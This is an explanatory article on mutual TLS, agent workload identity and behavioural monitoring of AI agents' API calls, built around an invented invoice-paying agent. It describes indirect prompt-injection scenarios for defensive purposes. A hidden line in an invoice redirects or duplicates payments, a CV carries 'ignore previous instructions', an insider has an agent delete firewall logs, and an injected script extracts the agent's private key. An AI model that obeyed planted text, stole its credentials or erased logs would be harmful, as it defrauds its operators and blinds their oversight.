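# Mutual TLS and the monitoring of AI agents' API calls for abnormal behaviour

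## What are mutual TLS and behavioural monitoring, and why do agents need both?

Transport Layer Security (TLS) is the protocol that encrypts most traffic on the web. Ordinarily only the server proves its identity, but in mutual TLS (mTLS) the programs at both ends of a connection do so, each with a certificate. Behavioural monitoring means recording what a program does, comparing the record with what its operators expect, and raising an alarm if the difference is large enough. Neither idea began with artificial intelligence. Companies have long used mTLS to connect their systems with those of business partners, and to link the many small services that make up one large application. It remains rare in web browsing because each user would have to install a certificate.

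AI agents are a new use for both techniques. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends mTLS for every call an agent makes to another agent or to a service. It also recommends checking running agents against baselines, which describe their expected behaviour, and alerting someone or pausing the agent when its behaviour looks unusual. The agencies advise against relying on any single mechanism. This advice is especially relevant to agents because a genuine agent with valid credentials can still make a call it shouldn't.

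### How a model's output becomes an API call

An API (application programming interface) is the set of requests that a program accepts from other programs, and an API call is one such request. On the web, each call starts with a method, such as GET, which fetches information, or POST, which submits data, often to create a record or trigger an action.

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly asks a language model what to do next and carries out the answer through tools and APIs. Consider an invented example, an agent that a company uses to pay its suppliers. Call it the invoice agent. For a typical invoice it makes three calls:

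- `GET /invoices/4711` returns the text of the invoice, with the amount and the sender's bank details.
- `GET /suppliers/208` returns the company's own record of that supplier, including the bank account on file.
- `POST /payments` sends an amount and an account number, and money moves.

Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, break this kind of work into a loop. An employee, or another system, tells the agent to process invoice 4711. The agent's program sends the model that instruction, along with descriptions of the available tools. The model returns text that selects a tool, here the one that fetches an invoice. The program turns the text into an API call, sends it, and adds the reply to what the model will read on the next round. The loop runs until either the model's output or the program's own code ends the task. (The paper is a draft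 for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards. One of its working groups has since adopted the proposal by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with a version of its own, so details may change.)

In this arrangement, the model only produces text, and ordinary code opens the connection and makes the call. Kasselman and colleagues insist that the model must have no access to the agent's credentials, since a malicious prompt could get the model to disclose them. The program therefore proves its own identity when it makes a call the model has chosen. Checking that identity gives no information about why the model chose to pay one account rather than another.

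### Keys, certificates and what TLS proves

The proof uses public-key cryptography. Each party holds a pair of mathematically linked keys, which are very large numbers. The private key stays secret, but anyone may have the public key, because nobody knows a practical way to work out the private key from it. The owner uses the private key to compute a digital signature over a message. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature came from the matching private key and that the message has not changed since it was signed. The main advantage over a password is that the private key never has to leave its owner's machine.

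A public key does not, though, show who owns it. A certificate is a statement that a given public key belongs to a named party, signed by a certificate authority (CA), a body or service that others trust to make such statements. For a public website, the CA is an outside organisation whose own key comes with the browser or operating system. For the invoice agent, it would more likely be a service that the company runs itself. Each end of a connection sends its certificate to the other, so certificates are not secret, and having a copy does not prove that the holder is the party named in it.

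*The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026) lists the properties that a TLS connection should have even if an attacker controls the entire network between the two ends. Outsiders cannot read the data or alter it undetected, and the server always authenticates itself, but client authentication is optional. When a customer visits a bank's website without client authentication, the browser checks that it has reached the real bank, but the bank has to request a password to identify the customer.

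In mutual TLS, the server also requests a certificate from the client. The client must use its private key to sign the messages that the two sides exchanged while opening the connection (the handshake). Those messages include new random values for each connection, so an attacker can't reuse a signature recorded from an earlier one. If the signature does not match the certificate, the server closes the connection.

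mTLS gives the payments server good evidence that it is connected to the invoice agent, but it does not produce a signed payment order that would convince a third party. The agent's signature covers only the handshake. Both ends then protect the traffic with keys that they share, so the server could in principle have written any later message itself. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its co-authors therefore claim too much when they recommend mTLS "to ensure non-repudiation", meaning that an agent's owner could not later deny that the agent made a call.

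### Who is calling, what it may do, and how it behaves

Authentication establishes who is calling, authorization determines what the caller may do, and monitoring checks whether the caller is behaving as expected. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Why M2M Authentication and API Security Must Work Together* (2026) says that many organisations conflate authentication and authorization, and notes that a machine with a verified identity and excessive permissions is still a risk.

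The invoice agent's certificate shows the payments API that the agent has opened the connection. Its permissions might let it read invoices and supplier records and post payments of up to £10,000, but not edit a supplier's bank details. Suppose it then posts forty payments in one minute, each for £9,900. The caller is genuine and every payment is within the limit, so a rule that examines one call at a time would allow them all. Only a comparison with the agent's usual daily activity would reveal the problem.

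Monitoring calls without certificates does not work very well, because a monitor can compare an agent with its own past only if it knows which calls were that agent's. Kasselman and colleagues draw identity, authentication, authorization and monitoring as a stack in which each layer depends on the guarantees of those beneath it. Many companies cannot tell their agents' calls apart. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a survey in which only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as separate identities, while 45.6% ran them on shared API keys. If the invoice agent shares a key with an agent that issues customer refunds, the log shows a single caller that pays suppliers and refunds customers, so a refund from the invoice agent would look normal.

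### The copied key and the doctored invoice

An API key is a string of characters that a client sends with its calls, much like a password, and the server accepts it from anyone who has it. The Cloud Security Alliance notes that such keys spread through code repositories, developers' laptops and outside integrations. Kasselman and colleagues call them an "antipattern" for agents because they are typically long-lived, hard to replace and not tied to a particular holder.

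Suppose a thief copies the invoice agent's API key from a script on a shared drive. If the payments API accepts the key alone, he can pay himself from anywhere in the world. If the API also requires mTLS, he can't send a single request, because the API key doesn't help him open a connection. Stealing the agent's certificate wouldn't help him either, unless he also took its private key. The Cloud Security Alliance's warning that thieves can replay stolen certificates until they expire applies only in that case.

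Private keys get stolen, particularly when their owners share them or store them carelessly. A thief who has the invoice agent's key passes mTLS as that agent, and the company then has to rely on permissions and monitoring. But the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its co-authors warn that an intruder with a trusted agent's identity can evade detection models tuned to normal behaviour, at least until he does something clearly abnormal.

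Some attacks involve no theft. In prompt injection, a model follows text it was given to process as if it were an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruitment system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve him for interview. Security specialists call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker has no access to the system and only writes something that the system will later read.

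Anyone who can send the company an invoice can do the same to the invoice agent. The attacker adds a line in white type on a white background, saying that the supplier has changed banks and that the agent should pay the new account below and skip the supplier lookup. The first GET call returns this line to the model with the rest of the invoice. The model then outputs a payment to the new account, and the agent's program sends the POST over a connection it opened with its own certificate and private key. mTLS correctly accepts the call, since the caller really is the invoice agent.

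David C doubts that anyone can completely stop a model from following instructions planted in the text it reads. SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command, can be properly fixed because a database can keep commands and data apart. A language model can't, because it predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. Training and careful marking of outside text lower the odds of a successful attack, but filters that look for known phrases are weak, since an attacker can endlessly reword the instruction. He therefore regards the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. Designers should assume that anyone who can plant text in front of the model can use every tool the agent has.

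That leaves permissions and behaviour. Permissions come first because they work whatever the model produces. A payments API that refuses any account not on the supplier's record blocks the payment requested by the doctored invoice. David C also likes a broader rule, which he takes from an exchange on X: while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. The rule is good, but taken literally it would prevent the invoice agent from paying invoices, because a stranger who sends one in has no right to make payments from the company's account, and an agent that has just read it would have none either.

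A company that wants its invoices paid automatically will therefore leave some permission open, which an attacker can try to exploit. A dishonest supplier whose account is already on file might hide an instruction to pay the invoice twice. Both payments go to an approved account and are under the limit, so the only sign of fraud, if there is one, is the pattern of two payment calls after a single invoice. Behavioural monitoring has to detect that pattern, and it cannot do so before the second payment.

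The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its co-authors describe a similar failure in a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's privileges to alter contracts and approve payments. No alert goes off, and the audit logs look legitimate because a trusted identity carried out every action. Seeing that identity in the logs can even delay discovery of the attack if reviewers take it as a sign that all is well.

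The misleading text doesn't have to be hidden, either. In another of the guidance's scenarios, a malicious insider tells an agent that installs software updates to apply a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent has write access to the whole file system and does both.

### Why older software needed less watching

Programs called APIs for decades before AI agents did, and nobody thought it urgent to monitor each one for odd behaviour. A payroll script makes the calls that a programmer wrote into it. Once the server has verified that the caller is the payroll script, and the operators know that nobody has tampered with the code, they can predict fairly well what it will do next. Bugs aside, verifying a program's identity gave operators most of the assurance they needed that it would behave properly.

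An AI agent's model chooses which API calls to make at run time, and its choices depend on what it has just read. Otsuka and colleagues point out that the same model can produce different outputs from the same input, so a credential that verifies what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its co-authors attribute this variation to randomness in the model, differences in the surrounding context and changes in the agent's environment.

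The same difficulty applies to permissions. Security engineers try to follow the principle of least privilege, giving a program only the access its job requires. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a consultation paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask the public, without proposing an answer, how to do this for an agent whose required actions may not be fully predictable when it is deployed.

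Agents' speed makes the problem worse. When a clerk pays forty invoices a day, she and her colleagues have time to notice if something is wrong, including with her own behaviour. An agent could pay the same forty in minutes. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its co-authors warn that such systems can outpace human monitoring. Monitoring therefore has to be automatic as well.

Agents' behaviour varies, which makes monitoring both necessary and hard. The baseline for a payroll script could be a list of four addresses, and a call to a fifth would mean something was wrong. The invoice agent may have a legitimate reason to make a new kind of call, such as looking up an exchange rate for its first invoice in Swiss francs. That call is an anomaly, a departure from the baseline, but it is harmless. A monitor that allows unfamiliar calls leaves some room for an attacker, but a stricter one will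 keep interrupting legitimate work. The agencies' answer is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and require a person's approval before any high-impact action. On a strict reading, the invoice agent should prepare payments for somebody else to approve.

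## How does mutual TLS prove who is at each end of a call?

Before the invoice agent's first call can reach the payments API, the agent's program and the API's server exchange ten short messages, called the TLS handshake. Rescorla specifies them in RFC 9846, the current TLS 1.3 standard, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published in July 2026. It replaces RFC 8446 but keeps the same version number, and software written to the older standard can still connect. Many systems still run TLS 1.2, although *New Protocols Using TLS Must Require TLS 1.3* (Salz and Aviram, 2026) rules it out for new protocols.

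### The ten messages

The client first sends a ClientHello, which contains a random number generated for this connection, the versions and ciphers the client supports, and a key share, which is the public half of a temporary key pair. The server picks a cipher and replies with a ServerHello, which contains its own random number and key share. Each side combines its temporary private key with the other side's key share to compute the same secret. An eavesdropper who has copied both messages can't feasibly compute that secret. Both sides encrypt everything that follows with keys derived from it.

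So after two messages the agent's program has a private line to somebody. The other eight establish who it is.

The server sends five of these messages without waiting for a reply. EncryptedExtensions settles any options still open from the ClientHello, such as which application protocol to use. CertificateRequest asks for a client certificate, which makes the connection mutual, since a client that receives no request must not send a certificate. It must list the signature algorithms the server accepts, and it can also list acceptable CAs. The server then sends Certificate, which contains its own certificate and those of any intermediate authorities, followed by CertificateVerify, which contains a signature.

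The last of the five is Finished, a kind of checksum over all the messages so far. Only someone with the connection's secret keys can compute it. If an attacker on the network had altered an earlier message, for example by removing the strongest ciphers from the client's list, the two ends would compute different values and the connection would fail.

The client checks all this and replies with its own Certificate, CertificateVerify and Finished messages. It can send its first API call immediately after them.

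This order protects the client's privacy, because the client sends its certificate only after the server has proved its own identity, and sends it encrypted. Before TLS 1.3, clients sent their certificates unencrypted. Scheitle (2018), in *Push Away Your Privacy*, showed that an eavesdropper could use these certificates to track individual people through Apple's push notification service. Apple promptly fixed the problem.

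### What CertificateVerify signs

The proof of identity is the signature in CertificateVerify, which each side makes with the private key that matches its certificate. When the invoice agent's program signs, the input consists of four parts joined end to end:

```
64 bytes, each with the value 0x20 (a space)
the text "TLS 1.3, client CertificateVerify"
one byte with the value 0x00
Hash(every message from ClientHello to the client's Certificate)
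```

A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and any change to the data changes the fingerprint. With SHA-256, a common hash function with a 32-byte output, the input the client signs is 130 bytes long. The server signs an input of the same form, but its text contains "server" instead of "client" and its hash stops at the server's own Certificate message. Botan, an open-source cryptography library, builds both inputs in one short function.

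Each connection has new random numbers and key shares, so the hash is different every time and a recorded signature is useless later.

An attacker can't relay a signature live either. He could lure the agent to his own server, which has a valid certificate for his own domain, and open a second connection to the payments API to pass the agent's signature along. The API would reject the signature because the hash the agent signed covers the server's Certificate message, which contained the attacker's certificate instead of the API's.

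The text about client and server prevents a signature that a service made as a server from being reused as a client's. Many services inside a company act as a client on some connections and as a server on others, and they may use one key pair for both. The receiver builds the input for the role it expects the other side to have, so a signature made in the other role won't verify.

The 64 spaces prevent an attack that was possible in earlier versions of TLS. In those versions, the server signed a message that began with the client's 32-byte random number, followed by its own. An attacker posing as a client could therefore choose the first 32 bytes of a message the server would sign, and those bytes might have a meaning in another protocol. The spaces now take the place of both random numbers.

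### Checking the certificate

A receiver must end the connection if the signature is invalid. Most other certificate checks are outside the TLS standard, and Rescorla refers readers to separate documents for them. He also leaves each application's designers to decide how to interpret certificates. Mistakes tend to occur in these checks and interpretations.

The receiver has to build a chain from the caller's certificate to a root certificate it already has. Suppose the company's root CA signed an intermediate CA's certificate, and the intermediate CA signed the invoice agent's. The payments server has the root's certificate, so it can check the root's signature on the intermediate certificate and the intermediate's signature on the agent's. It should also check that each certificate is within its start and end dates, and that the agent's certificate permits client authentication. The extended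 key usage field has separate values for authenticating a server and authenticating a client, so a company can issue a certificate that works in only one role.

The remaining check is of the name in each certificate. The agent's program connects to a particular address, so its TLS library has a name to compare with the one in the server's certificate, and libraries normally make this comparison automatically. The server only receives the connection, so it has nothing to compare the client's name with unless somebody has given it a list of permitted callers.

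Without such a list, the server admits every holder of a valid certificate from any CA it trusts. Suppose the company's CA has issued 400 certificates, one of them to an agent that posts the canteen menu. The payments API accepts that agent because its certificate is current, has a valid chain and permits client authentication. If the API has no separate authorization step, the agent can then pay suppliers.

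A server like this is easy to build by accident. GitHub's *mTLS* (2023), a blog post about errors in certificate authentication, starts with a simple set-up in Spring, a framework for Java programs. A few lines of configuration make the client certificate compulsory and point to a file of trusted roots, with no changes to the rest of the application. The post calls this "quite secure due to its simplicity" when a single root has signed all the client certificates. That is true if the root issues certificates only to programs that are allowed to do everything the API offers, which is seldom the case for a company-wide CA.

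The post's sample client command also uses the `-k` option, which skips the check on the server's certificate. This is harmless when the server is on the same laptop. If someone copied the option into an agent's code, the server could still check the agent's certificate, but the agent would not check the server's and would send payment details to whichever server answered.

Trusting a public CA for client certificates is even riskier, because anyone who controls a domain name can get a certificate from one. Until recently, a typical public certificate was valid for both server and client authentication, so a website's certificate could also be used as a client credential. According to SSL Insights' *Dual-EKU TLS Certificate Removal*, public CAs issue certificates for server authentication only from mid-2026, so companies that relied on them for client authentication have to find another source.

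The change has shown how little had been settled about the old practice. CA/Browser Forum's *Client Authentication* (2026) is a discussion thread in the body where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on their rules. One participant pointed out that browsers rely on the validated names in a server's certificate. He wrote that the forum still needed to find out what is relied upon "(if anything)" in client certificates before it could define how to validate it.

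### Certificates on a real network

The best evidence on how organisations use mutual TLS comes from one American university. In *Mutual TLS in Practice*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) logged the traffic crossing the edge of its network from May 2022 to March 2024. They counted 1.2 billion mutual TLS connections and about 3.4 million different client certificates, over 99% of them from private CAs. Over that period, mutual TLS rose from 1.99% to 3.61% of all TLS connections.

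Many of the certificates should have failed the checks described above. Some had an end date earlier than their start date, so they were never valid. Connections between one backup company's servers and 718 clients used such certificates at both ends for more than 700 days. Another 339 client certificates had expired roughly 1,000 days before the researchers first saw them. Apple had issued 337 of these for connections to its own servers, and Microsoft had issued the other two.

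Other certificates seem to have received little attention. OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography program, has "Internet Widgits Pty Ltd" as its default organisation name, and 73 clients made 69,069 outbound connections with certificates from an issuer of that name. Another 566,996 used certificates from an issuer named "Unspecified". One company had issued a client certificate valid for about 228 years.

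In about 13 million connections, both ends presented the same certificate. The client in such a connection has the server's private key, so an attacker who breaks into the client can impersonate the server. The context text in CertificateVerify does not prevent this, because anyone with the key can make a new signature for either role.

The headline figure of 37.84% needs careful interpretation. Dong and colleagues describe it in one place as the share of all observed connections whose client certificate lacks a valid issuer, and in another as a share of outbound client certificates. They classify certificates by whether the issuer's organisation field has a value. Leaving that field blank is sloppy, but a server that keeps a list of the exact keys it accepts doesn't need it.

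Dong and colleagues also treat the success of these connections as a sign of poor validation, which doesn't quite follow. If a client sends no certificate, or one whose chain the server finds unacceptable, the standard lets the server either end the handshake or complete it and treat the client as unauthenticated. Someone watching from the edge of the network therefore can't tell from a completed handshake whether the server accepted the client's certificate. Still, where both ends used certificates with impossible dates for two years, the most likely explanation is that neither was checking.

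The study lacks certificate data for the 40.86% of all TLS connections that used TLS 1.3, which encrypts certificates. Nearly two thirds of the inbound mutual TLS connections went to the university's health system. Fotouhi Tehrani, Osterweil and colleagues (2024) found in *How to Measure TLS, X.509 Certificates, and Web PKI* that TLS studies tend to disagree because their set-ups differ, rather than because the networks do. The faults found in the university study are real, but the percentages would probably be different among a company's AI agents.

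Application code can also undo a check that the TLS library made correctly. A client sends a list of certificates with its own first, and the standard advises receivers to tolerate extra ones. The library checks the signature against the first certificate only. If the application then searches the whole list for a name it recognises, a client can append a copy of someone else's certificate and impersonate its owner. Keycloak, an open-source login server, had a flaw of this kind (CVE-2023-2422) that let a client with one valid certificate authorise itself as any other client.

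### Late rejections, tickets and early data

In TLS 1.3, the client finishes its part of the handshake before the server has examined its certificate. The invoice agent's program can therefore send `POST /payments` before it receives an alert rejecting the certificate. If the server completes the handshake but treats the agent as unauthenticated, TLS does not notify the client. Rescorla notes that a client that needs to know has to find out from the application. The program should count a payment as made only when the API's reply confirms it.

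Later connections may involve no certificates. After a handshake, the server can give the client a ticket linked to a secret from that connection. The client presents the ticket next time, both sides prove that they have the secret, and neither sends a Certificate or a CertificateVerify, so the server is relying on the earlier authentication. A ticket lasts seven days at most, but a server can issue a new one on each connection, so in principle the chain could continue forever. Rescorla recommends limiting the total time, taking into account the certificate's lifetime and the chance that the company has since revoked it.

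Tickets can also permit early data, where the client sends its first request along with the ClientHello. This saves time, but the server has not yet contributed a fresh random number, so an attacker can copy the message and deliver it again. The standard warns that such replay matters especially for requests that rely on client authentication. A payments API should refuse early data, because a captured payment request might otherwise go through twice.

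Some designers want to ask for a certificate only when a client attempts something sensitive. TLS 1.3 lets a server do this after the handshake if the client has announced support for it. HTTP/2, a version of the web's request protocol, forbids this because many requests can share a connection at the same time, and the client could not tell which one had prompted the demand. The IETF's *Exported Authenticators in TLS* defines an alternative in which the application carries the proof itself. It is usually simpler to give the payments API its own address and ask every caller for a certificate at the start.

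### What a handshake costs

Mutual authentication adds no extra round trip, because the client sends its certificate and signature with a message it has to send anyway. The client has to produce one signature, and the server has to check that signature and the client's certificate chain. On current processors this extra work usually takes around a millisecond or less, which on most networks is less than the time spent waiting for messages to arrive.

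If a round trip between the invoice agent and the company's APIs takes 40 milliseconds, a call over a new connection takes 120 milliseconds, ignoring processing time. The first round trip opens the underlying network connection, the second completes the TLS handshake, and the third carries the call and its reply. If the agent opened a new connection for each of its three calls, it would wait 360 milliseconds per invoice. Over a single connection, the three calls would take 120 + 40 + 40 = 200 milliseconds. A hundred calls would take 12 seconds over separate connections and about 4 seconds over a single one.

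Nearly everyone reuses connections. GitHub lists it as an advantage of mTLS that the server authenticates the client once and treats every later request on the connection as authenticated. Resuming a connection with a session ticket avoids the certificates and signatures but still needs a round trip unless it uses early data, so tickets reduce delay less than one might expect.

Calls that reuse a connection rely on the signature made when it was opened, so a call made after a week relies on a week-old signature. TLS can replace the encryption keys while the connection is open, but this does not authenticate the client again, and the connection doesn't close by itself when the certificate expires. Operators who care about this set a maximum age for connections.

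### What possession of a key proves

A server that has made all the checks has good evidence that something with the invoice agent's private key took part in the handshake. The server never holds any of the agent's secrets, so, as *Client certificates aren't universally more secure* points out, an attacker who steals all of the server's credential data still can't impersonate its clients. The same article notes that only the server that ends the TLS connection gets this proof, so if a gateway ends the connection, the servers behind it have to trust the gateway.

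Whether the caller is really the invoice agent depends on who else has the agent's private key. In *Private Key Leaks*, Ferry and Valadon (2026) extracted 945,560 different private keys from the security company GitGuardian's collection of leaked secrets, which dates back to 2021. A leaked key is useful for impersonation only while a certificate for it is valid, so the number of usable identities must be smaller.

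TLS limits what a thief can do with an agent's stolen key, even while the key still works. The thief can impersonate the agent to the payments API, but cannot impersonate the API. The thief also cannot decrypt connections recorded before the theft, provided both ends used fresh temporary keys and have since erased them.

The handshake also doesn't check the agent's code. If an intruder modifies the program and leaves the key in place, the modified program still produces valid signatures. The signature also comes before any of the calls, so the invoice agent may have opened its connection at nine in the morning, hours before the model read the invoice that led it to make a payment.

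## How does an agent get its certificate, and what does the certificate name?

A new copy of the invoice agent has to prove its identity before the company's CA signs a certificate for it. Programs normally do this with a credential, but a copy that has just started has none. If the developers write a password into the code, everyone with access to the code has it. If a script delivers the password at start-up, the script needs a credential to fetch it. Engineers call this the secret zero problem.

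The solution is to get evidence from something other than the agent. The operating system records which user account a program runs under and which file it started from, and a cloud provider knows which customer rented a machine. Attestation means checking such evidence before giving a program credentials. *Workload Identity Practices* (Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho, 2025) describes how cloud and container platforms use this approach so that programs don't have to manage long-lived secrets.

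### From a bare machine to a certificate

SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard for workload identity, which means identity for running software as opposed to people or machines. SPIRE is open-source software that implements it. It consists of a central server, which can act as the company's CA, and a helper program on every machine. (SPIRE's developers call the helper an agent, but it has nothing to do with AI.)

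An administrator first registers the invoice agent with the server. In simplified form, the entry looks like this:

```
SPIFFE ID   spiffe://example.com/finance/invoice-agent
Machines    any attested machine in the finance cluster
Selectors   k8s:ns:finance
            k8s:sa:invoice-agent
```

The SPIFFE ID is the name that will appear in the certificate. Its first part, `example.com`, is the trust domain, meaning the set of systems under one authority. The rest is a path that the company chooses. The selectors are conditions a program must meet to get this name. These two apply to Kubernetes, a system that runs programs in isolated packages called containers. They require the program to run in the finance section of the cluster under an account called invoice-agent.

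When a new machine starts, its helper has to prove to the SPIRE server where it is running. On a rented cloud machine, the helper can send a document, signed by the cloud provider, that identifies the machine and the customer account. The server checks that the signature is valid and that the account belongs to the company. On the company's own hardware, the helper can use a key held in a security chip, or an administrator can give it a single-use code. The server then issues the helper its own certificate and sends it the entries that apply to that machine.

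Next, the invoice agent's program connects to the helper over a local socket, a channel that exists only inside the machine, and requests its identity without sending a password. The helper finds out from the operating system which process is connected, and from Kubernetes which container that process belongs to and which account it runs under. The program supplies none of this information, so it can't falsify it. If the information matches every selector in the entry, the program is entitled to the entry's SPIFFE ID. The agent that posts the canteen menu may be on the same machine, but it doesn't match because it runs under another account.

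The helper generates a key pair and sends the public key to the server, which returns a signed certificate. The helper usually does this in advance to save time. It then gives the certificate and the private key to the invoice agent over the socket. The SPIFFE ID goes in the field where a website's certificate has its domain name. The certificate otherwise follows the ordinary X.509 format that TLS normally uses, so the handshake works as usual.

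By default the certificate lasts an hour, and the helper replaces both it and the key about halfway through. A thief who copies the key can therefore use it only until the certificate expires, 30 to 60 minutes later. With a 24-hour certificate on the same schedule, he would have 12 to 24 hours.

### What attestation leaves open

The process still depends on trusting a party such as the cloud provider or the maker of the security chip, as well as the people who run the cluster. An administrator who can start any program under the invoice-agent account can get the invoice agent's certificate for that program.

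A stricter company can add the fingerprint of the container's contents as a selector, so that a modified program gets no certificate. Kasselman and colleagues call such checks posture assessment. The results can determine whether an agent gets a credential, what name the credential carries and how long it lasts, and a high-risk agent might need several independent kinds of evidence. But the fingerprint covers only what is in the container. The invoice agent's model probably runs on another company's servers, and the invoices arrive after attestation. An agent that has just read a doctored invoice would still pass all these checks and get its next certificate.

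Short lifetimes work best against an intruder who copies a key and leaves, because one who stays inside the program gets new keys from the helper twice an hour.

Kasselman and colleagues also claim that short-lived credentials remove the risk of downtime from expired credentials. Automatic renewal does prevent outages caused by forgetting to renew a certificate. But if certificates last one hour and the SPIRE server is down for longer than that, every certificate it issued will expire and the agents won't be able to open new connections. A company that chooses one-hour certificates therefore needs a very reliable CA.

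### The case for treating agents as workloads

None of this was designed for AI, but Kasselman and his five co-authors, who work at Defakto Security, AWS, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI and Okta, think it suits AI agents. Their draft, first published in March 2026, describes a model called the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS). Its central claim is that an agent is a workload like any other. The IETF's WIMSE working group, which deals with workload identity across multiple systems, has adopted the draft as draft-ietf-wimse-aims. Adoption means only that the group has agreed to work on it.

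AIMS gives every agent exactly one identifier, which can be a SPIFFE ID, and a credential that ties the identifier to a cryptographic key. The credential must have an expiry date and should be short-lived. The AIMS draft calls static API keys an antipattern, and they usually meet none of these conditions.

Lombardo, one of the co-authors, explains the reasoning in *Assembly Required*. He had repeatedly seen proposals for agent identity that included new token formats and credential renewal methods, although companies already ran working systems for both. He thinks the industry has enough standards but has not put them together, which he calls "an assembly gap". He accepts that agents carry different risks. They choose their calls at run time, a single task may cross several companies' systems, and many copies run for only seconds or minutes. Those short lifetimes are a good argument for SPIFFE,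 because nobody can issue certificates by hand to programs that run so briefly.

He also points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Snowflake now let a customer's programs authenticate with short-lived credentials from the customer's own identity system. The invoice agent could therefore call its language model without a static API key as well.

The working group liked the proposal but had doubts about its scope. According to the minutes of a June meeting (IETF, *WIMSE Interim*, 2026), Yaron Sheffer supported the work but said the draft felt like a "shopping list of standards" and did not make clear when each was needed. Justin Richer, who chaired the discussion, asked what it means for an agent to look like a workload.

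Sheffer made a more specific objection in his written review, quoted by Bu (2026) in *Re: Review of draft-klrc-aiagent-auth*. Workload identity suits software that a company builds and runs itself, but is much less suitable for agents rented from a vendor, because the company may be unable to attest them or put credentials into them. If the invoice agent ran on a software vendor's servers, the company would have no SPIRE helper on those machines. It would have to accept the vendor's word about what was running or get evidence from the vendor that it could check. This seems the strongest objection to AIMS, since many companies will buy their agents rather than build them.

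He also noticed that the draft covered issuing and renewing credentials but not retiring them. When a company shuts an agent down, it can stop renewing the certificate, but investigators may still need to look up the agent's identifier years later. If the company has since given the same identifier to a new agent, the old logs become misleading. The July version still has only two phases, issue and renewal.

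### Keeping the key away from the model

In the review, Sheffer also asked for the rule, now in the draft, that keeps credentials away from the language model. The invoice agent seems to comply easily, since only its program handles the private key.

The rule is harder to follow when an agent has a tool that runs commands, as coding agents usually do. Suppose the invoice agent could run short scripts in its own container to convert file formats. An attacker could doctor an invoice to get the model to write a script that connects to the helper's socket and requests an identity. The helper would check the container and the account, and because both matched, it would return the invoice agent's certificate and private key. Even if the model had never seen the key before, the script could then print it or send it to the attacker.

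Bu suggests a design that avoids this. A separate component holds the credentials and makes the authenticated calls. The part of the agent that deals with the model sends this component narrow requests, such as "pay supplier 208 this amount", which the component can refuse. The scripts then have to run where they can't reach the component's socket. An attacker who confuses the model could still request a bad payment but couldn't steal the key.

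### What Google, Amazon and NIST are doing

Google Cloud's Agent Identity uses the workload approach. It gives each agent deployed on Google's platform its own SPIFFE-based identity and a certificate that Google manages. Before Agent Identity, developers typically used service accounts, which several programs can share.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) relies mainly on roles, which are named sets of permissions. An agent running on AWS takes on a role and receives temporary keys, which it uses to sign each request to AWS. A program running elsewhere can get the same temporary keys by presenting a certificate from the company's private CA. AWS logs record the role and a session name. For a program on a rented virtual machine, the session name is normally the machine's identifier, so anyone reading the logs can tell apart two machines that use the same role.

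In a consultation paper from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, Booth and colleagues propose a demonstration project for agent identity, with SPIFFE among the candidate standards. The center builds working demonstrations from commercial products and publishes instructions for copying them. Booth and colleagues also ask what information an agent's identity must include and whether it should be permanent or last for a single task, questions on which the people who design these systems disagree.

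### The end of client certificates from public CAs

SPIRE's server is a private CA, trusted only by parties that have chosen to trust it. Some companies have avoided running a private CA by buying client certificates from a public one, but they are losing that option because of browser requirements.

Google's root policy sets the conditions a CA must meet for the Chrome browser to trust it. Google wants these CAs to issue certificates only for websites, so the policy requires them to stop including permission for client authentication. The deadline was originally June 2026, but Google moved it to March 2027. Chrome never handles the certificate that the invoice agent presents to a payments API, but the CAs comply because a public CA that lost Chrome's trust would lose most of its business.

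Some certificate authorities made the change before the later date. Let's Encrypt, which issues free certificates to a large share of the world's websites, stopped issuing certificates for client authentication in July 2026. Its ordinary certificates last 90 days, so the last ones valid for client authentication expired around the start of October. An agent that had used one as its client credential may have failed at its next renewal, even though its website certificate still worked.

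A CA can still sell client certificates from a separate root that isn't on Chrome's list. But a private CA is the better choice for most agents, because public CAs don't put SPIFFE IDs in website certificates. A public certificate could confirm only that the caller controls `invoices.example.com`, which is less useful than knowing which program is calling.

Calls between companies need more setup. If a supplier's agent calls the company's API, the company needs a copy of the supplier's root certificate. It must also accept that root only for certificates that name the supplier's own programs. Otherwise, the supplier's CA could issue a certificate in the name of the company's invoice agent, and the payments API would accept it. SPIFFE prevents this by linking each root to a trust domain. The payments API checks any certificate whose name begins with `spiffe://example.com` against only the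 company's own root.

### Workload, copy, model or owner?

The certificate in the example names `finance/invoice-agent`. That name stays the same even if the company runs twenty copies of the agent, changes the model every few months and lets three departments use them. People disagree about whether this is a strength or a weakness.

The working group's definition of a workload has changed. The first version of its architecture document, announced in the IETF's *I-D Action* (2024), defined a workload as one running instance of a piece of software. The March 2026 version, listed in the IETF's *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse) Internet Drafts*, allows a workload to have several instances. The IETF's *Workload Identifier* (2026), a related draft by Rosomakho and Salowey, lets the issuer decide how finely to assign names, and its March version adds that a name may refer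 to a single instance. AIMS requires exactly one identifier per agent, but this doesn't settle whether twenty copies count as one agent or twenty.

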